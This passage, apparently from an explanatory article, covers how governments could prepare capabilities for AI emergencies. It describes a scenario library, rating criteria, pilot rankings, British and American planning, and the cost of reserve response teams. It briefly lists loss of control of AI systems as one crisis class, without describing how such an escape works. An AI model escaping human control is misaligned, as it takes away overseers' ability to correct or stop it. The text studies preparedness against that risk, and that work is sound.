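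The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. The team describes each class by three features, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether a person approves the decisive action. The team looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations and, if several fit, prefers the most severe. The aim is variety, so an unlikely scenario counts as much as a likely one.

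Next, the team lists government capabilities. Each combines an action with something to act on, such as containing an AI system that is already in public use. Raters judge every capability against every scenario on five criteria:

- Applicable: the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- Deployable: a competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
- Necessary: nothing else could replace it, so the response would fail without it.
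- Effectiveness: how much it would help, on a three-point scale from negligible to major.
- Externalities: how much harm using it would do, on a three-point scale from financial and operational cost to severe or lasting damage.

The first three are yes-or-no questions. Each scenario also has a severity rating, which separates national crises from global catastrophes and threats to human existence. A government then chooses a decision rule and ranks the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one meets the rule.

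| Decision rule | A capability meets the rule in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | it has a major effect and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | it is load-bearing and the scenario threatens human existence |

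### What the pilot found

The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that result held in a larger study, a government could start work on coordination before agreeing on which AI threats were most likely or how cautious to be.

The exception came under the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions helps in almost every crisis, but it was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing AI systems in public use was decisive in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

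Loss of control was the most demanding class. Some of its scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of the 12 might still fail. Biological scenarios required few of the capabilities. The team also measured the gap between how often a class of scenario required a capability and how often a government could improvise one. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 for concentration of power, 38 for biological attacks and 36 for cyberattacks.

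Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and check their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that the networks that responded to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and Covid-19 formed during those emergencies.

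The ranking is tentative, as the researchers themselves say. They supplied the ratings, which are informed guesses for capabilities that no government has ever used. A complete table would need up to five judgements on each of the 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Coordination may rank high partly because it is so broad, since almost any crisis requires institutions to mobilise, and its rank doesn't tell a government what to buy.

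The raters also consider one scenario at a time, so they judge whether a competent government could improvise a capability while dealing with a single crisis. Of the pilot's findings, a compound crisis would therefore be most likely to overturn the most reassuring one, that existing institutions could absorb part of a biological attack or a cyberattack. The recommendation to choose a lead for each class has a similar weakness, because a biological attack during a cyberattack would have two leads.

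The table could still help with compound crises, because anyone can count the capabilities that two scenarios both need. If a loss-of-control scenario needs 12 of the 13 and another scenario needs five, they share at least four. Assessors could rank all 378 pairs of the 28 scenarios this way without any new ratings. They could also rank the thousands of pairs in Britain's risk register if someone first rated which capabilities each risk requires. The comparison would show which capabilities two crises share but not when those capabilities would run out. For that, raters would also have to estimate how many teams each scenario needs and how many the government has.

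### Britain's assessment and America's fifteen scenarios

Governments already plan this way to some extent. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment tests how well the government could respond to emergencies, supplementing the risk assessment, which ranks the emergencies themselves. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 2026 round, led by the Cabinet Office, covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and was the first to use red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. They consider the assessment the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the risk register treats AI as a slow-moving risk. But they found no body responsible for working out what such an emergency would require across departments.

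American planners drew their Target Capabilities List of 2007 from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. The scenarios from the mid-2000s also went on shaping it long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues make their choice of features explicit so that others can see the bias, and they recommend revisiting the library at agreed points. However, their library contains only AI crises, so planners could not use it to check whether responding to one would take people away from a hurricane. Adding a few ordinary disasters would fix this with little extra work.

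### General or specialised preparation

The all-hazards approach goes further and prepares general functions that are useful in any emergency, such as emergency communications and the delivery of supplies. Ireland's experience in 2021 supports it, since the health service also used the crisis meetings it had set up for Covid-19 to respond to the ransomware attack. The American cyber plan of 2016 takes the same approach. Several of its 14 core capabilities, including logistics, public warnings and operational coordination, would be just as useful after an earthquake.

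Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official who helped lead the 2016 advisers, argued to Behr for specialised preparation. When Superstorm Sandy approached in 2012, responders knew where it was heading, and they could see its impact once it struck. A cyberattack may affect the whole country, and hidden malware can strike again after the first attack seems to be over, so nobody can promise when services will return. General plans can also share a mistaken assumption, as the Irish health service's plans did about its computers.

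Planning by threat suits some parts of the response, and planning by capability suits others. Specialists in malware or infectious disease take years to train, and a general emergency manager cannot replace them. But warning the public, moving supplies and running an operations centre are much the same work in any emergency, so a separate organisation for each threat would waste money and leave the rarely used ones out of practice. CISA still lists common procedures with FEMA for cyber and other emergencies as unfinished work in the draft plan.

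One weakness of general preparation is that the functions shared by all emergencies are likely to run short first in a compound crisis. An outbreak and a cyberattack could need the same operations centre and the same public spokespeople, just as two simulated attacks in the TOPOFF exercises needed the same federal expert team. A country that relies on general functions should therefore have more than one set of them, with deputies authorised to run the second.

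### What idle capacity costs

Spare capacity is expensive because it is little used in most years. In the earlier example, a response firm with ten teams had about four idle in ordinary weeks, yet two in three victims had to wait when cases rose by half. With 14 teams, fewer than one in ten would wait at the higher rate, but eight teams would be idle in ordinary weeks.

If a team costs $2 million a year (an invented figure), the four extra teams cost $8 million a year, or $80 million per decade. If the higher rate lasts for only one year in ten, a private company has little reason to keep those teams unless customers pay it to stay available. For a country, the reserve is worthwhile if shorter waits in the bad year prevent more than $80 million of damage, including damage to patients and neighbouring hospitals that the firm doesn't pay for. This suggests that governments should pay for at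 least part of the reserve.

A reserve of money is cheaper to maintain. The United States has a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which CISA can use once the homeland security secretary has declared a significant incident and found that other resources are insufficient. Money can replace equipment and pay for overtime, but it is less useful when every trained team already has a client. FEMA had a similar problem in 2017, when it could hire thousands of call-takers but struggled to find experienced managers.

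Reserve teams can also do useful work that can wait. For instance, they could help small hospitals install patches and rehearse a network shutdown, which would reduce emergencies and keep the teams in practice. They would have to drop that work when a crisis began, so a hospital that had come to depend on them would lose their help when it was most exposed.
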